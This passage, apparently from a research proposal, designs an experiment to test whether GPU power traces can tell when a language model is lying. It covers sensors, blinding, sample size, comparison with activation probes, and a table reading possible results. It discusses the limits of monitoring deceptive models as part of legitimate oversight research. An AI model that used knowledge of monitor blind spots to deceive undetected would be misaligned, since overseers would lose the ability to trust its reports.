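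Tests should measure power with both the GPU's own sensor and a much faster probe on its power cable, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used. NVIDIA's readings leave out the main processor and the rest of the computer, a limitation Wang and colleagues note in their own energy figures. It would make sense to start with one model running alone on a GPU at a fixed clock speed, because a signal that can't be detected there is unlikely to be detectable on a busy server.

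The people labelling runs as honest or deceptive should finish before anyone analyses the traces. The analysts should fix their classifier and alarm threshold before they see the test labels. Honest and deceptive runs should occur in random order, so that the GPU warming up during the day doesn't correlate with the labels. The test set should contain topics, models, GPUs and days that were absent from training. Distinguishing an accuracy of 55% from chance by the usual statistical standards would take about 800 independent test runs, and repeats of one question wouldn't count as independent.

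Finally, the trace would have to compete with simpler methods on the same runs: counting tokens, having another model read the conversation, and probing the activations. The comparison would determine what a positive result meant:

| Result on unseen runs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The trace works only when lengths differ | The meter is an expensive way of counting tokens |
| The trace flags difficult honest answers as often as lies | It detects effort |
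| The trace flags wrong quiz options as often as lies | It detects false statements, whatever their purpose |
| The trace separates lies from all the controls, but activations do so better | It could help an outside inspector, but not the model's owner |

If the probes use all the relevant activations, a hardware monitor can't do better than the last row, because a trace can't contain more information about deception than the activations that produced it.
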